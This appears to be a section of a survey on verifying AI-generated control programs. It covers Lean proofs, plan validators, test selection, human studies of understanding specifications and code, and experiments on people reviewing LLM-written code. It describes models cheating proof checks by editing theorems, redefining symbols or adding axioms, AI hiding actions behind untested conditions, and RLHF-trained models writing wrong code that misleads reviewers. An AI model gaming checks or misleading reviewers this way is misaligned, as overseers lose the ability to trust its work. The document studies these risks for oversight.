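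A model whose code must pass Lean's checks can also cheat. It might edit the theorem, or redefine a symbol so that the same text states something easier to prove. It might add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, or exploit features of Lean that bypass the kernel. The researchers therefore reject code that changes how Lean interprets later lines, and check that the final file still contains the original theorem word for word. They also reject any proof that relies on non-standard axioms, and have a separate checker recheck the whole file from scratch.

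### What is left for a person to read

Lean can establish that the theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe the user's problem. A person still has to read three things:

- the statement of the theorem, which is a few lines long and the same for every domain
- the domain constraints, which determine which start states and goals count as valid
- the state invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and remain true after every action.

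The reader also needs to know the domain's actions, because the theorem is about plans made of those actions. In Spanner, the constraints include that there are at least as many spanners as nuts, no location can be reached from itself, every nut starts loose, and the goal is to tighten every nut. One invariant is that each nut is always either tightened or loose. A reader who studies the actions, constraints and invariants can skip the 99-line program and the 46 definitions and lemmas in its proof.

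The researchers wrote the constraints themselves, using the PDDL files, sample tasks and the programs that generate the benchmark tasks. They argue that this is reasonable because a user who wants a general plan has to specify which tasks it should solve. They left out Minigrid and Visitall, which suggests that specifying the tasks can be the hardest part of the job.

Lean catches some mistakes in what people write. Suppose someone reverses the comparison in the spanner constraint, so that it requires at least as many nuts as spanners. A task with two nuts and one spanner would then be valid but have no solution, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. The failed proof would look the same as the one in Transport, so someone would have to find out whether the constraint, the program or the model was at fault.

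A constraint that excludes too much does not cause such a failure, because it makes the theorem easier to prove. The Spanner program has the man walk to the gate at the end of the path, picking up spanners, and then tighten every loose nut without checking where it is. The theorem can hold only because the constraints place all the nuts at the gate. If somebody copies those constraints for a workshop where one nut is halfway along the path, the proof is still valid but does not apply to that workshop. The program will have the man try to tighten that nut from the gate, which is impossible.

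A small error in a specification can make a proof worthless. To state that the path has no loops, the researchers use `TransGen`, Lean's term for "reachable in one or more steps". If they had used `ReflTransGen`, which means "reachable in zero or more steps", the constraint would be impossible to satisfy, because every location can reach itself in zero steps. No task would be valid, and the theorem would be true of any program, including one that always returns an empty plan. A reviewer can guard against this by proving in Lean that a few real tasks meet the constraints.

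Invariants can have the same effect. The model has to prove that each action preserves them, so Lean will expose an invariant that some action breaks. "No spanner is at the shed" would pass this check, because the man can pick spanners up but can't put them down. But invariants also help define a valid start state, so adding this one would silently exclude every task that starts with a spanner at the shed.

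### Unwanted actions in a proven plan

The Spanner program picks up every usable spanner it passes, whether or not it needs them. If the path has four locations, with two nuts at the gate and 50 spanners along the way, its plan has 3 walks, 50 pick-ups and 2 tightenings, though 7 actions would be enough. The theorem holds for both plans, because it requires only that each action is possible and that the goal holds at the end. It doesn't cover whether other workers need the 48 extra spanners.

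The program also receives the goal as an input but never uses it, like the Delivery program that GPT-4 wrote in Python. It tightens every nut whatever the user asks for. This doesn't affect the proof, since the constraints only allow goals that require all the nuts to be tight. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a task such as leaving one nut loose for an inspection.

A person can extend the theorem to prohibit such actions. They can make the prohibition a precondition. For example, the Delivery domain could allow moves only to safe locations. They can also add a third clause to the conclusion, such as that the plan never picks up more spanners than there are nuts. The Spanner program violates that clause, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have to write a different program to prove the new theorem. Lean can enforce such a prohibition across infinitely many tasks, but only if someone thinks to specify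 it.

### Earlier proofs about decision trees

Researchers were generating policies for automatic verification before language models could write proofs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point, and each path through it ends in an action.

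VIPER learns by imitation, in the same repeated rounds of play and correction that Verma and colleagues used for their driving programs. It also keeps its trees small by using the network's estimates of future reward to concentrate on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce that reward. VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and final actions) for a perfect score at the video game Pong, while the same method with all mistakes weighted equally needed 7,967.

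Bastani and colleagues proved four kinds of property:

| System | Property | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | The ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum |
| A cart that balances a pole while moving right | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | A linear approximation of the physics |
| A cart that balances a pole in place | The pole settles upright after a small disturbance | A polynomial approximation of the physics |
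| Atari Pong | Small changes in the readings don't change the action | Checked at five game states |

The proof for the simplified Pong resembles the induction for the Tower of Hanoi. The claim is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Each return counts as a new start, so the claim covers a game of any length. Bastani and colleagues wrote the game's rules and the tree as one logical formula and used Z3, an automatic solver, to search for a starting position that would make the claim false.

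Although the 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, Z3 found a case where it failed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. After examining this case, the researchers found that either adding a question to the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer would fix it. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses.

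The first tree for the balancing cart earned the maximum reward without making the pole settle, because the reward only required keeping the pole above a certain height. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree to imitate a conventional controller with a stability guarantee. For Atari Pong, they couldn't prove that the tree wins, because they had no model of how the game responds to the paddle. The property they checked instead is much weaker, since a policy can also choose a bad action consistently.

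VIPER's trees are easier for a computer to verify than for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through the deep ones by hand. This matters less when the reviewer only has to understand the property being verified, but a person supplies VIPER's properties, as with the Spanner constraints.

### Checking plans on sample tasks

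Most generated programs come without a proof, and developers test them instead. In planning, the usual tool is VAL, a plan validator introduced by Howey, Long and Fox (2004). Given a domain, a task and a plan, VAL checks the preconditions of each action in turn and updates the state, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. It can also handle quantities that change continuously during an action (King's College London, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*).

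VAL therefore checks the full action sequence for one task as a reviewer would, and a computer can easily step through a million moves. The result is reliable only if the validator is correct. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) showed that existing validators had bugs and built one that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof system similar to Lean.

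Stein and colleagues used VAL to debug their Python programs on six small tasks per domain. Passing all six is weak evidence that a program works, because even if they were a random sample of the tasks the program will be run on, its failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The larger sets of evaluation tasks give tighter limits on the failure rate, but only for tasks of the same kind.

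Such tests can miss flaws, as they did in the lift domain, Miconic. GPT-4o's programs solved every test task by working out which building a floor belongs to from its name, such as "f1-b0". They fail on floors with other names, but the task generator never produces any. A program with this shortcut could not pass the Lean experiment, because the converter replaces names with numbers and the theorem covers every way of assigning them.

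Test results can also depend on chance. Some of the Python programs go through their input in an arbitrary order, which can change the plan they return. Stein and colleagues therefore ran each evaluation task with four random orderings and counted it as solved only if all four runs succeeded. A satellite program that passed could still fail when one instrument is already switched on at the start, a situation the generator never creates. Whether it fails may depend on which instrument it happens to use first.

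### Learning which tests to run

Some tests are expensive, for example when each one has to start a simulator or query a remote system. Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *FAULTLENS*, developed a way to choose a small number of tests by learning from faults planted in earlier programs. Their case study uses 20 generated Python functions, five for each of four database workloads. In each of 60 rounds, a function receives observations about the workload and decides which indexes to switch on, up to a limit of one or two. (An index speeds up certain searches.)

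Liu and colleagues first defined a full list of 1,620 or 2,700 test inputs for each workload. For every round, the list has values around each threshold, repeated observations, and pairs of observations in both orders. They then planted 98 faults in each function, such as a schedule that runs late or a threshold that is slightly wrong, and made ten harmless changes to each as a control. Running every version on every input took 4,120,200 runs. Of the 1,960 faults, 1,779 made a detectable difference, and 1,662 of those showed up only when the function ran.

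FaultLens uses these results to order the tests, taking them alternately from two lists. For the first list, it repeatedly picks the test that catches the most planted faults not caught by the tests already picked. Suppose test A catches faults 1 to 6, test B catches faults 1 to 5, and test C catches faults 7 and 8. FaultLens puts A first and C second, even though B catches more faults than C, because A already catches all of B's. For the second list, it disregards the faults and picks tests that cover as many different kinds of input and periods of time as possible.

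Liu and colleagues learned the order from three functions per workload and tried it on the other two, which had 582 faults that a test could catch. The table shows the percentage caught.

| How the tests were chosen | 4 tests | 8 tests | 16 tests | 32 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 77.7 | 91.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| First list only | 86.4 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Ranked by number of catches | 55.2 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
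| Random choice | 59.9 | 76.9 | 89.2 | 95.6 |

With 32 tests, at most 2% of the full list, the combined order caught 576 of the 582 planted faults (99.0%), while 32 random tests caught 95.6%. Most of the faults were easy to find, and careful selection mattered mainly when only a few tests could be run.

The second list helped catch unfamiliar faults. When the researchers withheld a whole type of fault during learning, 32 tests from the first list alone caught an average of 84.6% of that type, while the combined order caught 94.9%. Schedules shifted by some number of rounds were the hardest to catch, and the combined order missed almost a third of them.

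These percentages would be hard to achieve on a newly generated function, because there is no correct original to compare it with. In the experiment, a test catches a fault if the altered function's output differs from the original's or breaks a rule. A reviewer of a new function can still check general rules, such as the limit on indexes or that the order of the observations makes no difference, but a function that consistently picks the wrong index breaks none of them.

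The full list of tests has gaps too. One workload has three kinds of observation, but no test input contains all three at once, so a fault triggered only by that combination would pass all 2,700 tests. An AI system could hide an action behind a condition that no test meets. Liu and colleagues warn that planted faults may not resemble real ones and that their precautions are not enough for running hostile code safely. There was also little need for a short list in this study, since the full list took only about 59 milliseconds per function.

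Functions that passed every rule could still perform badly. Of the 20 functions, 17 passed all the rules, but when Liu and colleagues ran the functions on real databases, 15 of the 20 had 95th-percentile response times more than 5% worse than those of a cautious reference policy. Two functions that had passed every rule were about 40 times slower than the reference. Proving or disproving these slowdowns from the code would have required a model of the database's performance.

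### Comparing a proof, a full trace and a test suite

| Method | Tasks covered | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of completeness | Every task that meets the constraints | Each action is possible and the goal holds at the end | Tasks outside the constraints, and any harm the theorem doesn't mention |
| Full trace, checked by a validator | One task | The same, for that task | Faults that appear only in other tasks |
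| Test suite | The chosen tasks or inputs | No fault appeared on those inputs | Faults that need a different input |

The best method depends on how much the program's behaviour can vary. The 20-disk Hanoi function produces a single trace, so a validator can check whether its moves are legal and its final position is correct without the need for a proof. For the delivery robot with its 30 yes-or-no observations, only a proof can cover every case, and only if someone can state the right conditions.

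A trace is useful even for a program that is already proven, because it contains every action and a reviewer can check it later for properties that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, someone who unrolls the Spanner program on the task with 50 spanners will see that 50 of the 55 actions are pick-ups. They can then add a limit to the theorem, and the next proof will have to show that the program stays within that limit in every task.

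## Experiments on whether people can predict what a program will do

With a machine-checked proof, the reviewer doesn't have to read the program, but a person still has to read the specification and judge what it allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this. The researchers first collected 25 papers that describe specifications in temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, as understandable to humans. None of the 25 papers had tested that claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

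### Capture the flag in temporal logic

The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which gives each rule a time window. G ("globally") means that a condition holds throughout the window, and F ("finally") means that it holds at least once. The following made-up specification is for a blue robot in a game of capture the flag:

F[0,20](blue at flag) ∧ G[0,20](blue not next to red)

The specification requires blue to reach the flag at some step from 0 to 20 and never be next to a red robot during those steps. Suppose blue wins by bringing the flag home without being caught. A plan that does this meets the specification, but so does a plan in which blue reaches the flag and stays there. To guarantee a win, the writer has to add the journey home. The first part becomes F[0,20](blue at flag ∧ F[0,20](blue at home)), and the requirement to avoid red robots has to extend to step 40.

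Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a general volunteer pool and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that specifies and verifies systems mathematically. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications, each with a starting position on a grid. For each one, they said whether every plan that meets the specification wins, some of those plans lose, or no plan can meet it. The red robots never moved. Participants earned 67 cents for each right answer, and the best scorer received another $25.

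The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with large differences between people. Half of the specifications in the test were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants also leaned toward "valid". Most of their answers were right for valid specifications and wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the flag example, they would picture the robot coming home and miss the possibility that it stays at the flag. Wrongly answering "valid" is the worse mistake for a reviewer, because it means approving a specification that permits the harm.

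Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text, and as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Complexity made no significant difference either, although participants made slightly more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications. The specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that almost any real mobile robot would need longer ones.

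People who knew formal methods better tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The 13 participants who counted as familiar with the field were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. A manager therefore couldn't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

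Experts rarely practise this task, and Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how people would perform with real robots. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a single trace satisfied a specification. Those participants did better, although they also had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. The comparison is loose, because they had all used temporal logic before and chose between two answers instead of three. Still, the result fits the idea that checking one action sequence is easier for people than considering every sequence a text allows.

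### Running a program in one's head

People who read a program often *trace* it, working through its steps on a particular input. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) measured how much of a program's state people can keep in working memory, the brain's short-term store. They ran four online experiments, each with 15 people who had passed a short Python test, and told participants not to use paper.

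In the first experiment, participants saw ten assignments such as `x = 4` for two seconds each, then had to recall the values. They remembered about seven on average. Variables named after random nouns were no easier to remember than single letters. People differed widely, and five of the 15 participants averaged nine or more.

The second experiment added arithmetic. Each line of an 11-line program defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and participants saw one line at a time without being able to look back. On average, they got as far as line 8 before making a mistake. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 were what Crichton and colleagues call substitutions, answers that would be right if one variable were replaced with another. For example, if x = 7, t = 6 and b = 13, someone who gives x − b as 1 has probably used t instead of b. Half of the calculation errors occurred within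 the first three or four lines, but the typical substitution came at line 7, when there was more to remember.

A reader who can see the whole program doesn't have to memorise every value. In the third experiment, the program stayed on the screen, but each line was blurred until the participant pointed at it, so the researchers could follow what people read. In about half of the trials, people started at the top and worked down. In the others, they started at the last line and traced back through the variables it depended on. This strategy skips irrelevant lines, but the reader has to remember where to return. People who used it returned to each line 1.37 more times on average than those who worked down. When Crichton and colleagues put the steps into separate functions in the fourth experiment, the two strategies no longer differed significantly, perhaps because readers now had to jump around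 in either case.

A person can't trace the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi function this way. When it prints its first move, 20 calls are in progress, each with its own number of disks and arrangement of the three pegs. Writing the calls down on paper would solve the memory problem but wouldn't shorten the trace.

The programs in these experiments had no loops or branches, and their variables never changed value. Control programs use loops, branches and changing variables, so they may well be harder to trace. On the other hand, the experimental programs were random arithmetic with no purpose, and a programmer who recognises a familiar pattern in real code may not need to trace it at all.

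*Input Size* (Blasius, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, kept the code the same and varied only the input. Twelve computer science students worked out the results of 15 short recursive Java functions, one of them inspired by the Tower of Hanoi. With larger inputs, they took longer and made more mistakes. Their accuracy fell most sharply on functions that call themselves at least twice, as the Hanoi function does. With only 12 novices, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect if they were tracing the execution, since larger inputs made the execution longer without lengthening the code.

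### Trusting the recursive call

One of Blasius's examples of such a function looks like this in Python:

```python
def c(n):
    if n <= 1:
        return 1
    return c(n - 1) + c(n - 1)
```

Tracing `c(10)` means following 1,023 calls. A reader can instead notice that `c(1)` is 1 and that each further step doubles the result, so `c(10)` is 2⁹, or 512. This is the same reasoning by induction that proves the Hanoi function correct, and it takes no longer for `c(100)`. To reason this way, the reader has to treat `c(9)` as a known value instead of tracing it.

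Many students find this hard, partly because they misunderstand what a recursive call does. Baron and Feitelson summarise research on these errors in *How A Data Structure’s Linearity Affects Programming and Code Comprehension*. People who understand recursion picture each call as a new copy of the function, which returns control to the copy that called it. A common mistake is to believe that everything stops when the function reaches its simplest case. Someone who believed this about the Hanoi function would predict that it prints nothing, because the calls go down to zero disks before the first move.

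Baron and Feitelson also compared recursive functions with loops that do the same work, in an experiment with 101 people, most of them from industry. People understood the recursive version better in one case and the loop better in another, and in two cases there was no major difference. Benander and colleagues had found in 1996 that students understood a recursive search in Pascal better than a loop, but the advantage disappeared when McCauley and colleagues repeated the study in Java in 2015.

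How hard a function is to understand seems to depend more on how much work is left after the recursive call than on whether it uses recursion or loops. In *Why Is Recursion Hard to Comprehend?*, Baron and Feitelson (2024) showed 139 people short Python functions and asked them to describe what each one does. Of the 85 who reported their experience, 62 had programmed for at least three years. Every function that participants had to describe was called `func`, so nobody could guess the answer from the name.

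Some of the functions used *tail recursion*, where the recursive call is the function's last step. In the hardest task, the function reversed a linked list, in which each item stores the location of the next one. The ordinary recursive version has to change several of these links after the inner call returns, and people understood the tail-recursive version much faster. When the function reversed one of Python's built-in lists instead, the ordinary version had only one simple operation after the call, and people understood it faster. In a task about counting how often an item appears in a list, about 20% of the answers for the tail-recursive version were wrong, roughly three times as many as for the ordinary one. The tail-recursive version had to pass along a running total so that the call could come last, and readers found this confusing.

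The Hanoi function is the difficult kind because it still has to print a move and make a second call after the first inner call. Baron and Feitelson suggest teaching functions with several recursive calls only in the third of four stages. Their results probably understate how well readers can do, because nobody taught the participants to reason by induction or asked them for a proof.

Induction can also fail if the reader trusts the inner call too easily. Suppose the last line of the Hanoi function were `move(n - 1, spare, source, target)`, with two pegs swapped. A reader who sees `move` and thinks "now the smaller disks go on top" will approve it. The induction hypothesis covers what a call does with the pegs it receives, so the reader has to check every argument and confirm that n gets smaller. Running the function with two disks exposes the swap in three moves, because the small disk ends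 up on peg A.

### Matching a robot's program to its behaviour

The most direct evidence for a reviewer of control programs comes from *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis. They gave people computer-generated programs for controlling an agent, along with several videos, and asked which video matched each program. Participants also rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5.

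One group of 33 people, with an average age of 23, read programs for Karel, a grid-world robot. Trivedi and colleagues generated programs for Karel with LEAPS, while Bashir and colleagues used a different search method. All participants first read a tutorial on the robot and its language and answered review questions.

| Karel task | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase to a marker | 4.3 | 75% |
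| Find the way through a maze | 4.0 | 69% |
| Put a marker on every square | 2.5 | 66% |
| Collect a marker from each corner | 2.9 | 56% |
| Add markers where some already lie | 3.1 | 31% |

Even with the clearest program, a quarter of the answers were wrong. The percentages have a margin of error of 13 to 15 points, but the difference between the staircase program and the last one is too large to be chance. People's ratings were a poor guide to their understanding. They rated the last program highest of the three harder ones, but fewer than a third could tell what it did. The program that puts a marker on every square had the lowest rating, but 66% chose the right video. Some participants said they could easily rule out wrong videos for that task, so this figure may overstate how well people understood the program.

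Bashir and colleagues showed another 60 people, mostly with little programming experience, two programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player controls many units. Each program was shown in its original form and in an *obfuscated* form, with added code that never changes what the program does. For the originals, 56% and 59% of people chose the right video, compared with 49% and 40% for the obfuscated versions. The ratings fell significantly, but the drop in right answers could be due to chance.

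Some of the added code looks sensible. In one snippet, units that can harvest resources do so unless they are builders. This code has no effect because only builders can harvest, but a reader has to know the rules of the game to see that.

### Editing LEAPS programs

Trivedi and colleagues tested understanding differently, by asking non-experts who knew basic programming to read and improve LEAPS programs that performed poorly. The programs covered three Karel tasks: adding markers where some already lie, collecting one from each corner, and collecting one from every square. Participants raised the reward by an average of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that people can diagnose and correct these programs, which they can't do with a neural network's weights.

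The exercise shows that someone can find a useful change in a short program, but it is weaker evidence that they could have predicted what the program would do. A person may see that the robot should turn at a wall and add that instruction without understanding the rest of the code. The percentages also depend on the starting score. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is an improvement of 100%, but the maximum score is 1, so a program that starts at 0.81, the average LEAPS score on the first of these tasks, can't improve by more than 23%. The sample also seems to have been tiny, since the paper's acknowledgements thank three people for taking part.

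### Run time and file size as stand-ins for readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) start from *simulatability*, or how readily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do. They split this into the effort of working out one action, which they measure by the time a computer needs to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy, which they measure by the policy's size in bytes.

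To make these figures comparable, they first rewrite every policy as plain Python with one operation after another, and call this *unfolding*. Otherwise, a neural network that uses fast library routines could seem simpler than a small set of rules. One of their unfolded policies is for MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With clearer variable names, its main lines are:

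```python
left = 0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.63
right = -0.763 * position + 8.237 * velocity + 0.054
```

The car takes the action with the highest number. At position −0.5 with no velocity, the three numbers are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car pushes right. If it's moving left at 0.02, they are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. From a few examples like these, a reader may notice that the car mostly pushes in the direction it is already moving. This policy is highly simulatable, since a person with a calculator can find any action in a minute. But as with the driving programs of Verma and colleagues, a reader can't tell from the code alone whether the car reaches its goal.

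Kohler and colleagues generated about 40,000 policies by imitating neural networks, and measured the run time and size of four types: linear formulas like the one above, ordinary decision trees, decision trees whose questions combine several readings, and small neural networks. Ordinary trees ran faster than neural networks because the computer follows only one path through the tree. A network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type offered the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. A neural network was best for landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best for the video game Pong.

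They did not test these measures on people. The evidence for the measures is that they agree with published user studies, which found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations. Those studies mostly concerned models that classify one case at a time, such as predicting a protein's function, not policies that act over many steps.

The measures also don't yet handle programs with loops whose length depends on the state, since the unfolded program would change size from step to step. Yet these loops let a few lines replace a long action sequence. Unfolding the Hanoi function would turn five lines into more than a million, and that size would be a reasonable measure of effort for someone who traces every step, but not for someone who reasons by induction.

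### One language model explains and another rebuilds

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a measure called LINT. It rests on the idea that if someone can describe a program's behaviour in ordinary language, and someone else can rebuild the program from the description, then the program is interpretable. Language models play both parts:

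1. The explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language, and describes in ordinary English what the program does. It may not use technical jargon or go through the code line by line.
2. The verifier checks that the description keeps to these rules. If it doesn't, the explainer tries again.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a new program.
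4. An ordinary program compares how the two programs behave.

For a program π, the score is B(π, reconstruct(explain(π))), where B measures how similarly two programs behave. One version of B is the fraction of a set of game states in which both programs choose the same action. The explainer's rules prevent it from listing every weight of a neural network, which the reconstructor could copy without anyone understanding the program.

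In the 2023 paper, Bashir and colleagues tested LINT only on obfuscated programs, with GPT-4 in all the roles. They assumed that obfuscation makes a program less interpretable, and LINT scores did fall as they added more useless code. They repeated this test in the later study with people, and scores fell again. The MicroRTS programs averaged 0.72 in their original form, 0.65 with some useless code and 0.58 with more.

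The later study also compared LINT with the human answers. For Karel, LINT's correlation was 0.45 with people's ratings and 0.20 with whether they chose the right video. For MicroRTS, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.13. All four are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in right and wrong answers. Some of that weakness is unavoidable because a single multiple-choice answer depends partly on luck. LINT did better than GPT-4's direct ratings of the programs, which had correlations close to zero or slightly negative.

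LINT was best at separating very clear programs from unclear ones. The staircase program scored 0.93 and the maze program 0.63, while the other three Karel programs scored below 0.05. But 66% of people chose the right video for one of those three and 31% for another, a difference that LINT's scores did not reflect. LINT is therefore a reasonable way to discard the least readable of many generated programs, but not to decide whether a person will understand a particular one.

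Bashir and colleagues also warn against training a system to produce high LINT scores, because the explainer might learn to pass on the program in a form that only another model could use. A stronger model than GPT-4 could probably rebuild more programs, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read.

The score can also miss rare actions. Suppose the explainer described the altered Hanoi program, which makes two extra moves, as an ordinary solution to the puzzle. The rebuilt program would match more than 99.999% of the altered program's moves and receive a nearly perfect score. The video question can miss rare actions too, since two programs that differ in one rare action can produce the same video.

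### Longer programs and better-prepared readers

These experiments give little support to the assumption that short control programs are understandable. One of the Karel programs that Bashir and colleagues print has seven lines, and people who had just read a tutorial on the language still made many mistakes with such programs. But most of the participants were students or volunteers new to the task, and a professional reviewer could spend an afternoon on the same program with paper and a simulator. Stein and colleagues, for example, worked out from the code where some of their generated planning programs would fail.

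Nobody has measured how understanding declines as programs grow from the lengths in these experiments to lengths like the 83 lines of the Blocksworld program. It may not decline steadily. A long program made of separate parts, each with a clear purpose, could be easier to follow than a short one where every line depends on all the others. Baron and Feitelson's results also suggest this, since people sometimes understood the shorter or more regular version of a function less well.

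The participants also answered different questions from the ones a reviewer faces. Choosing a video tests whether someone understands a program's general behaviour, but a reviewer who has to rule out a forbidden action needs to know about every run, including unusual ones. Only Siu and colleagues asked people to consider every plan a text allows, and they used specifications instead of programs.

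None of the studies gave some people a program and others its action sequence, then compared how many faults each group found. Siu and colleagues suggest two ways to help reviewers, but tested neither. One is to show example runs next to a specification. The other is to ask people to pick the valid specification from several instead of approving or rejecting one, which is meant to counter the habit of answering "valid".

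## Experiments on people reviewing code written by AI

Nobody had trained the sources of those programs to win a reader's approval, but developers do train language models this way, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters sometimes approve wrong programs, the training rewards whatever made those programs look right.

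### Ten minutes per program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF training makes a model's wrong programs harder to catch. The study used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs for 250 of these problems. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own tests and run the code, and earned up to $9 for a confident right answer. They didn't know whether the model had written a program before or after the training.

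Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. They based this reward on a pilot study in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between reviewers (0.63) and higher than that for passing the full set of tests (0.49).

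| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that reviewers approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Training barely increased the number of correct programs, but it raised the approval rate by 14.3 percentage points. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

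In one problem, a cinema sells 25-ruble tickets to a line of people holding 25-, 50- or 100-ruble notes, and the program has to decide whether the clerk can give everyone change. Before training, the model's program looked one and two places back in the line without checking that anyone was standing there, and reviewers easily saw the mistake. After training, the model's program included that check. It was wrong for other reasons, but it passed all five tests that a reviewer wrote.

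The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, which the training had prepared the model for. In another example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, while the original model's passed 58.3%. Reviewers found the fault in the original model's program because it was in a separate function, but missed the faults in the trained model's program because it passed all their own tests.

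Wen and colleagues also trained a version that earned its reward only by passing all the tests, which made the reward harder to earn with a wrong program. On a sample of 160 problems, this version wrote correct programs more often, and reviewers' false approvals rose much less.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and found what they consider major bugs. The training software cut off long texts, so in the other half of the study, where the model answered questions about stories, the model usually didn't receive the part of the story it needed. They repeated one version of that training with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose to about 70% instead of staying near 50%.

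Chandna and colleagues made only exploratory checks on the programming half. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, so the model received only the beginning of them. A model given only part of a problem is unlikely to solve it but can still learn to write programs that look correct. Even so, they would be "somewhat surprised" if the bugs explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that such cut-offs are common in training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid them.

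The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading programs. It has much less effect on the finding that reviewers approved almost half of a set of wrong programs after spending nine minutes on each. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with human reviewers, so the evidence for that finding is still limited to ten students and one small model.

The model had about 7 billion parameters and at first solved only about a third of the problems. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, which changes how likely an approved program is to be correct. If reviewers approve 80% of correct programs and 47.9% of wrong ones, and 65% of all programs are wrong, then 53% of the approved programs are wrong. If only 10% of all programs are wrong, that figure falls to 6%. But the second calculation assumes that the remaining mistakes are no harder to see. They may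 well be harder, since a better model has already eliminated the easy ones.

### Reading an assertion instead of the program

Reviewers could read something shorter than the program, such as an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions about a function's result. They give the example of a function that should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. With different variable names, the model's assertion was:

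```python
assert not result or any(abs(a - b) < threshold
                         for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The assertion requires some pair of numbers to be close enough if the result is True. The condition `a != b` was meant to stop the code from comparing a number with itself, but it also excludes equal numbers at different places in the list. For the list [3, 3] and a threshold of 1, a correct function returns True and the assertion raises an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the result is False, so a function that always returns False would pass.

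Each participant judged ten assertions, half of them correct, for functions drawn from a set of 26. The wrong ones were logical mistakes made by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues also tended to call specifications valid. A reviewer who approves half of the wrong assertions will later trust tests that check the wrong thing.

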